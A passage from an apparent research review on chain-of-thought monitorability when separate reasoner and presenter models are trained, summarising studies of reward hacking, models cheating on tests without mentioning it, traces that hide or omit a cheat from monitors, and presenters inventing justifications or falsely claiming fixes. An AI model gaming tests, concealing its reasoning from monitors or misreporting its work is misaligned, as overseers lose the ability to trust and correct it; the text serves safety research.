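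The model could easily leave out its reasoning about the cheat because the tasks didn't require it to write that reasoning down. Once it had read the stored answer, the number was in its context, and its next command could use the number without any discussion in the trace. On a task that required long reasoning about the cheat, the model would fail if it left that reasoning out, so it would have to keep the reasoning visible in the trace, disguise it or give up the cheat.

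A commenter suggested testing this by adding steps to the detector puzzle. Several detectors would respond to different properties, and a final detector would depend on a combination of them. A small model probably couldn't solve this version without writing about detectors. If the traces stayed readable, that would support the view that models have difficulty evading monitors on tasks they can't solve without their traces.

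The authors expected that it would be hard to produce hidden codes by penalising answers alone, and mentioned earlier work that had struggled to induce them through reinforcement learning. Another participant in the thread reported some success. In an experiment on stories about what different characters know, penalising a few names led the model to use nicknames or filler words instead, even for names it hadn't seen in training, and the model relied on some of these substitutes in its reasoning. The participant doubted that a penalty on the answer would have the same effect, because a name repeated in a closing summary isn't needed to solve anything and the model could just drop it.

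### Runs that would separate the explanations

The researchers called their version of the split "very naive". In the note, they compared one model with two and gave the full reward to every model they trained. Testing a few more arrangements would show much more clearly where the pressure comes from.

| Arrangement | Spillover that could reach the trace | In the July note? |
|---|---|---|
| One model, full reward on trace and answer | Shared-weight and conditioning | Yes |
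| Two models, full reward for both | Conditioning | Yes |
| One model, task reward only on the trace | Shared-weight | No |
| Two models, split reward | Neither one directly | No, though the authors proposed it |
| Frozen presenter, reasoner on full reward | Conditioning, with a presenter that never learns discretion | No |
| Frozen reasoner, presenter on full reward | None through the reasoner's weights | No |

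Freezing the reasoner would be the simplest check. In the one-reply puzzle, its traces would then vary only by chance, and that variation would show how much of the difference between runs to ignore. In the terminal task, any further loss of the penalised phrase would have to come from the text the reasoner reads, including the presenter's replies.

When the presenter is frozen, the penalty can fall only if the reasoner changes what the presenter reads. If the penalised word still appeared in the traces, conditioning spillover would look weak, at least for that task. If the word disappeared in nearly every run, the evidence for conditioning spillover would be much stronger than the evidence from the paired runs.

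Applying the split reward to a single model would test the effect of shared weights on its own. This is practical because Anwar and colleagues already apply different training signals to a single model's trace and answer. Their reward for informative traces updates the model only through the trace's tokens. A second term limits changes in how the model answers after a given trace, and it updates the model only through the answer's tokens.

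A developer with only one model can't freeze the weights that write the trace without also freezing those that write the answer. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes an approximation in which the model is trained to reproduce the actions in recorded examples, such as complete tool calls, but not the reasoning. A separate penalty grows as the probabilities the model assigns to the reasoning text drift from the original model's. If a similar penalty kept "detector" in the traces, it would be a low-compute alternative to a second model, but it would also preserve any flaws in the original reasoning.

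### Pairs that other groups have trained

Other groups besides Wan and colleagues, who trained a planner and a solver, have trained pairs of models for purposes other than monitoring. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) uses a method similar to the frozen-presenter run. It trains a small model to write advice for a larger, frozen model, and rewards the small model based on the larger model's output. Adding a presentation penalty to that reward and checking the advice before and after training would provide much of the missing comparison.

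*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the closest independent experiment to a frozen reasoner. Kim and Lee wanted solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could check. Earlier researchers had found that training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate, a loss they called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee first trained a solver with 7 billion parameters only to get the right answer, then froze it. They trained a translator, built from the same base model, to rewrite the solver's work so that a smaller model, the verifier, could tell right answers from wrong ones. To make the verifier harder to fool, they also trained the translator in a dishonest role, writing convincing solutions with wrong answers.

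On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right, and the solver with its translator got 56.9%. The translator's final answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable got 22.3%. Kim and Lee point out that this model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may instead explain some of the gap. They also ran no tests with human readers.

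The result suggests that a presenter can change how an answer reads without making it less accurate, as long as the reasoner stays fixed. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because the translator had to keep the solver's final answer but could still leave out a doubtful step. Kim and Lee partly guarded against convincing mistakes by reducing the translator's reward when it made a wrong answer more convincing than its other attempts at the same problem. Applying this penalty requires knowing the right answer, and developers often don't know it.

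Before it was frozen, the solver trained for eight passes through the problems on a reward for correct final answers. Only then did freezing it keep the translator's training from altering its working. Kim and Lee did not study what a monitor could learn from that working.

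## When reward for getting the task right changes the reasoning

Under a split reward, the reasoner trains only on whether the task succeeds. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that this does not affect the trace in some settings but does in others. The result depends largely on whether the task reward measures the right thing, and on whether the training run includes other terms that act on the trace but that no one thinks of as reward.

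### When rewards on the trace and the answer conflict

In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026), Max Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a way to predict what a reward will do to monitorability before training starts. They divide the total reward into a part that depends only on the answer and a part that depends only on the text of the trace:

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}(y)+R_{\text{trace}}(z)$$

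Rewarding the answer affects the reasoning the model carries out, because the model has to do whatever work a good answer requires, whereas rewarding the trace affects the words in the trace.

The two rewards are in conflict if text that scores well on the trace reward cannot describe the reasoning needed for a high answer reward. In OpenAI's penalty experiment, for example, cheating passed the tests, but any trace that mentioned cheating lost points. The rewards are orthogonal if some text can score well on the trace reward and still describe that reasoning. If a developer rewards traces written in capital letters, for instance, a trace can still include a plan to hack the tests, written in capitals. The rewards are aligned if writing high-scoring text makes the model reason in ways that also improve its answers, as when a grader rewards sound steps in a calculation. Kaufmann and colleagues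 predict that only conflicting rewards will reduce monitorability.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, the model put a backdoor into some code and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model tracked coin flips and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. One of the conflicting rewards was a length penalty on the coin task, which led the model to use abbreviations that made it unclear what it was reasoning about. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to train on. The researchers think this is because current models strongly tend to reason openly, which could explain why some earlier attempts to produce obfuscation failed.

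If a reasoner is trained on task reward alone, its trace reward is zero for any text. An accurate description of the reasoning scores as well as anything else, so the task and trace rewards are orthogonal by definition and the trace should stay monitorable.

The split complicates this, because the reasoner's task reward in effect requires a trace from which the presenter can produce a passing answer. In the invoice example, the trace has to convey the patch, but not the fact that it works only for the three invoices in the tests. If the same holds more widely, task reward will tend to keep the content of the answer in the trace but do nothing to keep the reasons behind it, which a monitor often needs.

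The prediction also rests on two assumptions. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that traces start out transparent, and they are mainly concerned with cases where the important reasoning takes place in the trace. If a model can work out how to get the reward without writing anything down, answer reward can change its behaviour and leave the trace unchanged.

### Early gains from task reward

Some good evidence supports the optimistic view. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models, of 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting. In most of their tests, they added hints to questions and checked how well a monitor could detect a hint's influence from the trace.

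They scored this with g-mean², a metric from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. It multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor flags (the true positive rate, or TPR) by the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone (the true negative rate, or TNR):

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that never flags anything scores 0, even though it raises no false alarms, and one that flags a random half of cases scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

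During the first 300 training steps, the gain in g-mean² ranged from 0.06 with science questions to 0.17 with instruction-following tasks. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from a gain of 0.09 with a mixture of all the data to a loss of 0.04 with mathematics alone. The early gains are somewhat inflated because they use the best score reached in those 300 steps. Models that got better at the tasks did not reliably become easier to monitor.

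Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. They did not find that the models had come to rely more on their traces. The hints were in the prompt, so a model that pays closer attention to the prompt will probably mention them more often. The gains may not extend to mistakes in the reward, because the prompt doesn't describe those mistakes.

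### When the reward measures the wrong thing

Yan and Hewitt studied that kind of mistake. They trained three open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano) on three tasks. For each task they wrote a true reward, which matched the stated instructions, and a faulty one, which favoured something else. They trained one copy of each model on each reward and gave both copies the same prompts. All the rewards depended only on the output, so none penalised the traces.

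| Task | Stated instruction | What the faulty reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Judging | Score two responses fairly, where people had rated them equal | Giving about 0.9 of the preference to the response labelled as Gemini's and 0.1 to Claude's |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Passing at least one test and failing at least one |

On average, 87% of responses from the models trained on the faulty rewards were hacks, compared with 5% for the copies trained on the true rewards. The rate was at least 93% on the length and judging tasks and between 59% and 67% on coding. A monitor built on GPT-5.6 Luna read the traces and flagged only 18% of the hacking responses.

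Yan and Hewitt report two versions of g-mean². The reward-intent version measures whether a trace reveals which reward the model was trained on. Its TPR is the share of traces from models trained on the faulty reward that the monitor flags, and its TNR is the share of traces from models trained on the true reward that it doesn't flag. The average score was 0.17, lower than the 0.25 a monitor could get by tossing a coin. The score was low because the monitor missed many hacks, even though it raised few false alarms.

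The intervention version asks whether the trace reveals a hack in that particular response. Models sometimes fail a test by accident, so this version first estimates what share of the hacks the faulty reward caused. If $h_f$ and $h_t$ are the hack rates under the faulty and true rewards, that share is

$$E=\frac{h_f-h_t}{h_f}$$

and the score is

$$\min\Big(1,\frac{\text{TPR}}{E}\Big)\times\sqrt{\text{TNR}_f\times\text{TNR}_t}$$

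TPR is the share of the faulty-reward model's hacks that the monitor flags. $\text{TNR}_f$ is the share of that model's honest responses that the monitor doesn't flag, and $\text{TNR}_t$ is the same share for all responses from the true-reward model. On coding, GPT-OSS-20B hacked 67% of the time under the faulty reward and 15% under the true one, so $E$ is about 0.78, and a monitor that flags 78% of the hacks gets the maximum score for detection. The average score on this version was 0.13.

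### Why the traces kept discussing the stated task

On the length task, some answers ran to three times the word limit while the traces were mostly about staying within it. Yan and Hewitt explain that the models reason mainly about what is in the prompt, yet still learn to maximise the reward. If traces about staying within the limit lead to long answers as often as traces about ignoring it, training favours neither kind, so the answers change while the traces stay the same.

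Here the new behaviour mostly never entered the trace, whereas the OpenAI model's plan to cheat disappeared from its trace after the model was penalised. A developer who looked for signs of concealment, such as a sudden drop in suspicious language, would find none.

The coding results were less uniform. In some runs the GPT-OSS traces contained a draft of the solution, and the monitor could find the bug in it. In others the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left almost nothing to check. Replacing a weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with GPT-5.6 Luna raised the two scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. The change made no real difference on the judging task, where the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

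These prompts openly contradicted the reward, which an ordinary training mistake might not do, so Yan and Hewitt repeated the length task without stating a limit. The average intervention score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19, and the reward-intent score fell from 0.32 to 0.23. Two of the models became harder to monitor, but GPT-OSS-120B became easier because its traces listed many topics to cover, which suggested a long answer.

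Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found the same pattern with a more familiar mistake. They asked models from Google's Gemma 3 family to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing tests that the models could see. The 4-billion-parameter model soon passed nearly all of these tests but only about 32% of hidden ones. It often submitted a lookup table of the expected outputs for the visible tests, but its traces almost never included any mention of this.

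### Whether a split would behave the same way

In each experiment, a single model wrote both the trace and the answer. Applying the results to a separate reasoner and presenter is an inference, and whether it holds depends on which of the two learns the hack.

Under a split reward, the faulty task reward updates both models. The presenter might learn to exploit it by writing long answers regardless of what the trace contains. A monitor reading the reasoner's trace would then find no sign of the hack. This could be worse than in a single model, because a reasoner with separate weights might not represent the hack at all. If the presenter is frozen, it can't learn the hack, so the reasoner can raise the reward only by changing what the presenter reads.

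Yan and Hewitt tested something close to this second arrangement by having the original, untrained model write answers from the traces of models trained on the faulty reward. On the length task, about 90% of these answers exceeded the limit, though Yan and Hewitt had set it so that the untrained model would rarely do so. About 82% of the answers on the judging task were hacks, as were about 30% on the coding task.

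So on two of the three tasks, a model that had never learned the hack produced it when given only the trace. The length traces caused this by listing many topics. The judging traces often ended with the biased scores, which the untrained model copied. Neither pattern looks clearly wrong in a single trace, since a fair judge could also give one response a score of 0.9. A monitor that compared many traces might detect that Gemini always won, but the monitor in this experiment read them one at a time.

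This is partly encouraging for monitoring, because a hack that has to pass through the trace leaves evidence there. But the test doesn't show how a reasoner and presenter would divide the work if they trained together.

### Helping the model put the reward into words

Yan and Hewitt's remedy, reward description training, tries to describe in the prompt what the reward favours, because the models write about what is in the prompt. The developer first does an ordinary training run, sampling responses to 50 held-out prompts every ten steps and storing them with their rewards. Another language model then reads responses to the five prompts whose rewards varied most and suggests eight short descriptions of what the reward favours. The developer keeps the description that most increases the untrained model's reward when added to its prompt.

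Training then starts again from the original model. The model sees the description in half its attempts at each prompt, but the update treats every attempt as a response to the plain prompt. Attempts that discuss the reward's real preference tend to score higher, so the model learns to discuss it even without the description. When Yan and Hewitt included the description in every attempt, nearly every trace repeated it, and the rewards no longer distinguished traces that mentioned the preference from traces that didn't.

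The share of hacks flagged rose from 18% to 85%. The intervention score rose by 24 points, from 0.13 to 0.37, and the reward-intent score by 42 points, from 0.17 to 0.59. The gains differed a good deal between tasks, as these averages over the three models show:

| Task | Intervention score, before and after | Reward-intent score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
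| Judging | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |

The large gap on coding comes partly from how the two versions count failures. A model that tries to write a partly wrong solution may fail every test, which earns no reward and doesn't count as a hack. In the intervention version, a monitor that correctly detects the model's intent is then counted as raising a false alarm.

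Other flags really were false alarms. On the judging task, the description of the true reward mentioned favouring an exact tie regardless of quality. Models trained with this description repeated that preference in their traces, and the monitor flagged them although they were doing what the developer wanted. Some descriptions of the true coding reward were also wrong. According to one, the reward favoured solutions resembling a reference program, but the reward only checked the tests.

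The developer doesn't need to know the hack in advance, but the method requires a full extra training run, access to the rewards, and a flaw regular enough for a language model to describe in a sentence or two. Yan and Hewitt's faulty rewards were consistent across a whole task, which probably made them easier to describe than scattered mistakes in thousands of different tests. A developer who learns from the description that the reward favours solutions that fail a test could just fix the reward. The training seems most useful where a fix is impractical, or where nobody is sure the description is right.

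Jia and colleagues change how the update reaches the weights, while keeping the prompt and the reward the same. Their most consistent method updates the weights only through the computation the model performs while processing the trace. On the code-repair task, this made the model mention the lookup table in its traces much more often, though it kept using the table. In a separate run, they trained on mathematics with no hints or faulty tests, then added misleading hints afterward. Ordinary training made the model less likely to mention these hints, but with the modified update it still mentioned them often. The modified update also preserved accuracy on questions without hints. They tested models of up to 12 billion parameters, so the method's value for much larger ones is unknown.

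A further option is to train the reasoner directly for monitorability, which puts deliberate pressure on the trace.

### A penalty on drifting from the starting model

Even with a good task reward, a training run may contain a term that acts on the trace. Many developers subtract a penalty when the model's output becomes too different from that of the model they started with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this stops the model from exploiting errors in a learned reward. Researchers call it a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Applied to a reasoner, it changes the update to

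$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R_{\text{task}}(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\Big]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term depends on the trace's text, so it is a trace reward in Kaufmann and colleagues' sense, even though no grader reads the trace.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a March 2026 paper by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported a side effect of this penalty. The researchers trained open-weight models on very hard programming problems with three known ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could fail. The prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and using the required format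 for the trace earned 1.

Most of the models learned to cheat anyway. Without the penalty, the Olmo 3 models usually discussed the cheat in their traces. With $\beta$ at 0.02, they more often attempted an honest solution there, and the answers then contained the cheat. The researchers had also told the models that their reasoning must match their output.

In a June follow-up, the same team found the effect in three repeated runs of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. A Qwen model of similar size often cheated with no mention of it even without the penalty, and did so nearly every time with it. The penalty accounted for only 2–3% of the training loss.

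The researchers suggest that the models could cheat without reasoning about it. A reader of the March report tested this informally by deleting one released model's whole trace, and the model still cheated in all 20 sampled answers. Discussing the cheat in the trace therefore added no reward, but it still incurred a penalty because the starting model would rarely have written such a discussion.

An invented example gives a sense of the amounts. Suppose that the starting model would announce a cheat in 1 trace out of 1,000, and the trained model now does so in half of them. With $\beta$ at 0.02, each announcement costs

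$$0.02\times\ln\frac{0.5}{0.001}\approx 0.12$$

points. An equally unusual cheat in the answer also costs 0.12 points, but it earns 4 for passing the tests. The announcement is worth its cost only if it makes the cheat succeed noticeably more often. If it doesn't, training gradually removes it and keeps the cheat.

This account fits the result into Kaufmann and colleagues' framework. The penalty favours traces that resemble the starting model's honest attempts, while the task reward favours cheating, so the two conflict. The account also raises a problem for the similar penalty in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*. If the model learns a hack, its original reasoning will no longer describe its actions.

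Penalising drift only in the answer roughly halved the rate of unannounced cheating. It is unclear why the rest remained. Shared weights could be part of the reason in a single model, and using separate models to reason and answer would remove that part. The researchers also tried deducting half a point whenever the trace and the answer didn't match, and the traces then described the cheats. But they used the same language model to apply the deduction and measure the result, so some of the improvement may reflect what that model classifies as a match.

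The models that discussed their cheating in their traces gave more misaligned responses on unrelated tests than the models that cheated without mentioning it. The researchers suggest that reasoning openly about a hack may lead a model to absorb the bad behaviour more deeply.

The team was unsure how much this matters in commercial training, because the cheats they studied were simple and worked on every problem, and leading companies don't disclose whether they use such a penalty. *DAPO*, a widely used training recipe, leaves it out, but some published recipes for large open-weight models include it or something similar.

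### What training on task reward alone guarantees

If the task score ignores appearance and the presenter works equally well from frank and vague traces, the reasoner gains nothing by either hiding or admitting a shortcut.

Admissions that a fix is incomplete can therefore become less common even when nothing in training penalizes them. Early in training on problems like the invoice example, the reasoning may include an admission that the bug is still there, because the reasoner has just tried and failed to fix the date handling. After thousands of similar problems, the reasoner may write the narrow patch straight away, so there is no failed attempt to report. The patch must still appear in the reasoning for the presenter to use, so a monitor that reads code carefully could catch the problem, but one that looks for an admission would probably miss it.

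A claim of "task reward only" also has to be true of every term in the reasoner's update. A KL penalty, a length limit or a formatting bonus can each favour some traces over others, though a developer may not think of them as supervising the reasoning. Outsiders often can't check whether such terms were used. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT*, a review of published training methods, found that many developers of open-weight models don't state how much optimisation pressure they put on the trace. The UK researchers argue that a company claiming not to optimise its traces should disclose these indirect terms too.

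A developer can check some of this before relying on the trace. They can score a sample of answers with hidden tests, as Jia and colleagues did, to see whether success on the visible tests reflects real repairs. They can also delete the trace and have the presenter answer alone to see whether a hack depends on the reasoner. If the presenter still produces the hack, the monitor has to read the presenter's output as well.

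## What passes through the context the two models share

Even when the two models have separate weights and rewards, the presenter reads text from the reasoner, and in longer tasks the reasoner also reads text from the presenter. By choosing what each model reads, the developer determines which differences between traces can affect the reward and how much presentation training can change the reasoner's later traces.

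### What the presenter reads

The presenter can read the whole trace, a filtered version or only a conclusion. In the discussion of the July note by lukemarks and colleagues, Kokotajlo described a setup in which the presenter reads both the reasoner's long thinking and its conclusion. He suggested that a third model might then summarise the trace accurately for the user, leaving out dangerous material such as instructions for making bioweapons. In all of these setups, the monitor can still read the full trace.

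In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) rank the available evidence by how close it is to the model's computation, with internal activations closest, followed by the raw trace, a processed trace such as a summary, and the explanation given to users. They argue that summarising can remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not measure these effects, but the effects would apply to a presenter that reads a summary just as they would to a monitor.

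### Two traces with the same message

Suppose the presenter reads the prompt and a message $m=f(z)$, where $f$ is a fixed rule such as "copy the last block of code in the trace". The score of a trace is then

$$Q_\phi(z)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x,f(z))}\big[R(y)\big]=q_\phi\big(f(z)\big)$$

If two traces produce the same message, the presenter reads identical text after either one, so both have the same expected reward. Write $P_\theta(m\mid x)$ for the combined probability of all the traces that produce message $m$. The reasoner's gradient becomes

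$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_m q_\phi(m)\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(m\mid x)$$

The reward can change how often the reasoner produces each message, but it cannot directly favour one trace over another with the same message.

In the invoice example, the frank and vague attempts end in the same patch. If the message contains only the patch, the presenter never reads the admission that the patch works only for the test cases. Any deduction for disclosure then falls equally on both traces, so there is no pressure on frankness even if the reasoner trains on the full reward. This helps when a grader gives one overall mark that the developer can't divide into task and presentation. It also removes the pressure that a split reward leaves when the presenter handles frank traces badly.

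The balance between the two traces can still drift. Ordinary gradient ascent on the logits pushes each trace in proportion to its current probability. If their shared message scores 0.1 above average, a trace with a 40% probability gets a push of 0.04, and one with a 10% probability gets 0.01. This strengthens whichever habit was already more common, whether or not it is frank.

A more serious limit is that frank reasoning may lead to a different message. Suppose vague traces always end in the patch, while frank ones end in the patch 70% of the time and otherwise in a statement that the bug remains. If the average reward is 0.9 for the patch and 0.4 for the statement, frank traces average $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.4=0.75$. Vague traces average 0.9, so training favours them even though the presenter never reads the reasoning.

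### Who writes the message

The simplest arrangement is for the reasoner to end with a short message telling the presenter its conclusion. But the reasoner writes that message, so the reasoner's update has the same two terms as the single-model gradient, with the message in place of the answer. Training on the full reward favours messages that lead to presentable replies, and the same weights write the trace, so shared-weight spillover returns through the message. Conditioning spillover also remains, because the message depends on the trace. Schulz considers it unclear whether indirect pressure of this kind could go further and drive a model towards encoded reasoning.

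Extracting the answer by a fixed rule only partly avoids the problem, because the reasoning model still writes the extracted text, and training on that text updates the same weights that produce the trace. *Reason or Recite* (2026), for example, describes a system for reasoning about traffic anomalies in video that splits the output at the marker ending the reasoning and takes what follows as the answer. The effect on the trace probably depends on what the rule extracts, since a paragraph of advice has much more room for tone than a number or a block of code.

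A third model with its own weights could write the message instead. This would remove shared-weight spillover, but the equal-reward argument would then hold only for traces that lead the third model to write the same messages equally often. A model that reads the whole trace may include the admission in its message, or it may pass on too little. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that the reasoning summaries returned by OpenAI's interface were empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under three prompt settings, though the models had used thousands of reasoning tokens. OpenAI writes those summaries for customers, but a presenter relying on them would often have had nothing to read.

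| Source of the message | What answer reward can act on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trace | Any difference the presenter reacts to | Conditioning spillover is unrestricted |
| A fixed rule | The extracted text, and habits it shares with the rest of the trace | Fails if the reasoner departs from the expected format |
| The reasoner's own conclusion | The conclusion, from the same weights as the trace | Shared-weight spillover returns |
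| A third model | Any difference the third model passes on | May leak frank material or omit what the reply needs |

### What a narrow message costs

Suppose a user with back pain asks whether ibuprofen is safe and mentions taking tablets for blood pressure. In its trace, the reasoning model concludes that a short course is usually fine, then notes that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys when combined with some blood pressure medicines and that the user hasn't named theirs. If its message to the presenter is only "yes, a short course at a low dose", the presenter has to think of the interaction on its own.

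As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 such users take one of the medicines concerned. Suppose also that a presenter passes on the caveat 95% of the time when it gets the full trace, and adds it unprompted 40% of the time when it gets only the conclusion. The number of at-risk users who get no warning would then rise from 5 with the full trace to 60 with the narrow message.

The presenter may also make up reasons for a conclusion it can't explain. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found single models doing this on questions with planted hints. In one case the trace supported option B, but the visible answer gave a new medical justification for option D, which the hint had suggested. That model had its own reasoning in context. A presenter that receives only "D" has no reasoning to report, so if it is told to explain the answer, it practically has to invent an explanation.

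The developer could widen the message by adding a field for conditions under which the advice doesn't hold. But if graders prefer short, confident replies, a reasoner trained on the full reward will earn more by leaving the field empty. A wider message is therefore safer with a split reward.

A stronger presenter may also need less from the trace. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues in which readers tried to predict whether answers were correct. How much adding summaries or traces helped depended substantially on how strong the reader was and whether it could see the prompt.

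### How much the trace reveals about the answer

A narrow message also limits what a monitor can learn about the reply from the trace. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, describe the link between the two texts with conditional mutual information. This is the average amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer, for someone who already knows the prompt:

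$$I(Y;Z\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,z)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The numerator is the probability of the answer after this trace, and the denominator is its probability averaged over all the traces that might have come before it. Suppose half the replies to the invoice request contain the narrow patch and half contain a real repair. If the trace always shows which one is coming, reading it provides 1 bit of information. If the presenter chooses between them independently of the trace, each still has a 50% probability after the trace is read, so the trace provides 0 bits.

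Let $A$ be a property of the answer that a monitor looks for, such as whether the patch is a hack. Anwar and colleagues define the uplift, $\delta$, as the accuracy an ideal monitor gains by reading the trace as well as the prompt. They prove that

$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(A;Z\mid X)},\qquad I(A;Z\mid X)\le I(Y;Z\mid X)$$

If $I(A;Z\mid X)$ is 0.005 nats, the uplift is at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The trace can help only if it carries some information about the answer. That isn't sufficient, because a trace could determine the patch's variable names without giving any clue to whether the patch is a hack.

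Anwar and colleagues' experiments use one model to write both the trace and the answer, but the proof requires only that the trace come before the answer, so it also covers a separate presenter. If the presenter ignores the trace, the numerator always equals the denominator, so the information and the uplift are both zero. Even a completely honest trace wouldn't help anyone predict whether the reply contains a hack. Every trace would also earn the same expected reward, so answer reward would put no pressure on the reasoner. Conditioning spillover happens through the same dependence that makes the trace useful for predicting the reply. Narrowing the message weakens both the spillover and the trace's predictive value, while a split reward keeps the dependence and changes which reward reaches the reasoner.

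An ideal monitor that has the message can't predict the reply any better by also reading the trace. A real monitor may still do better with the trace, because an admission there that a patch is narrow is much easier to read than the patch. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for this kind of difficulty. The analysis also covers only properties of the prompt and answer, not whether the reasoner intended to mislead the user.

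A real monitor that reads only the trace has to predict what the presenter will do with it. Anwar and colleagues call the error in that prediction the information gap, and show that it disappears if the monitor uses the answering model's own predictions. When separate models reason and answer, a developer could approximate this by having the presenter write several replies from the same trace and giving them all to the monitor.

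Under faulty task rewards, Yan and Hewitt's traces still discussed the stated task. Such rewards can also weaken the link between trace and answer. Anwar and colleagues measured this by training a model on two tasks with faulty rewards and no monitor penalty. One reward accepted any negative number as the solution to a mathematics problem, and the other accepted any formal statement that compiled, even an empty one. Monitor accuracy fell sharply. The estimated information also fell, though it tracked monitor accuracy only loosely in the formal-statement task.

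Their remedy adds a reward when an answer is more probable after its own trace than after the other traces sampled for the same prompt. With this reward, the model stopped hacking on a coding task and never started on the mathematics task, even though another reward encouraged it to fool the monitor. On the formal statements, hacking became less common but didn't disappear. In a split, the developer could give this reward to the presenter alone, which would train it to use the trace without directly rewarding the reasoner for particular wording. This would also make conditioning spillover easier, so the remedy would work best with a split reward.

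### What the reasoner reads back

In a conversation, the presenter's first reply, $y_1$, becomes part of what the reasoner reads before writing its second trace, $z_2$. If $x$ stands for everything the user writes, then

$$P(z_2\mid x)=\sum_{y_1}P_\phi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(z_2\mid x,y_1)$$

This leaves out any earlier traces that stay in the context. Presentation training changes $\phi$, and so changes the second trace even when the reasoner's weights $\theta$ are frozen. The second trace might adopt the reply's discreet wording or rely on a false statement in it. If the reply falsely claims that the sorting bug is fixed and the user then asks for the same function for credit notes, the reasoner may build on the broken code as if it were fixed. A monitor reading only the second trace would find an honest mistake and no plan to deceive.

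Keeping earlier traces in the context would help, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* instructs developers to keep traces while tool calls continue and drop them after a final answer. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* also describes removing old reasoning while carrying previous outputs forward. If a split system handled traces this way, the presenter's account would be the reasoner's only record of what it had worked out in earlier exchanges.

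In Anthropic's more recent practice, by contrast, developers pass back an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, unchanged, in conversations and tool use, according to *extended thinking models*. For new accounts using Claude Fable 5.1, the system now also checks whether the developer has edited the earlier history, according to *preserved thinking*. But the developer MiniMax, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), complains that many applications fail to pass the reasoning back even where the interface supports it.

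In long conversations, the shared context may also include a summary of earlier turns. Anthropic's compaction feature, for example, summarises older turns and keeps recent ones word for word. A developer who splits the work between two models would have to choose whether the summary draws on the reasoning traces, the replies or both. A summary of the replies alone would still lack whatever the presenter left out, even after the original exchange was gone from the context.

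One remedy is to show the reasoner both its own earlier conclusions and the presented replies, clearly labeled. If it saw only its conclusions, it wouldn't know what the user had read and couldn't make sense of a question such as "what did you mean by 'mostly'?" A developer could measure the remaining effect by replaying conversations with replies from the untrained version of the presenter and comparing the reasoning traces that follow.

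Shared instructions can also put pressure on the reasoning. If both models share a prompt that tells the presenter not to mention shortcuts, the reasoner may follow the same rule in its trace. Separate prompts prevent that, but a prompt that explains how the presenter is scored could still influence a reasoner in training. Anwar and colleagues found something similar when they trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with their information reward. Under an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of traces contained the answer at least twice, compared with 26.0% when the prompt described the scoring method and how to exploit it. With that same prompt but only the task reward, the figure was 2.0%, so the description had much more effect when training rewarded acting on it.

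### Who writes the tool calls

Suppose an agent handles the invoice repair in three turns. It opens the function and its tests in the first turn, edits the function and runs the tests, which pass, in the second, and reports to the user in the third. The reasoner writes a trace before each turn, but one of the two models also has to write the tool calls, the requests that open files and run commands.

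In the terminal task that lukemarks and colleagues used, commands were part of the output, which implies that the presenter wrote them in the paired runs. A presenter in that position writes the patch in the second turn of the invoice task, so presentation reward trains the weights that choose the patch. It might write a narrow patch even though the trace planned a real repair. The reasoner would then read that the tests had passed and might reasonably conclude that its plan had worked. The monitor would need to read the commands as well as the trace.

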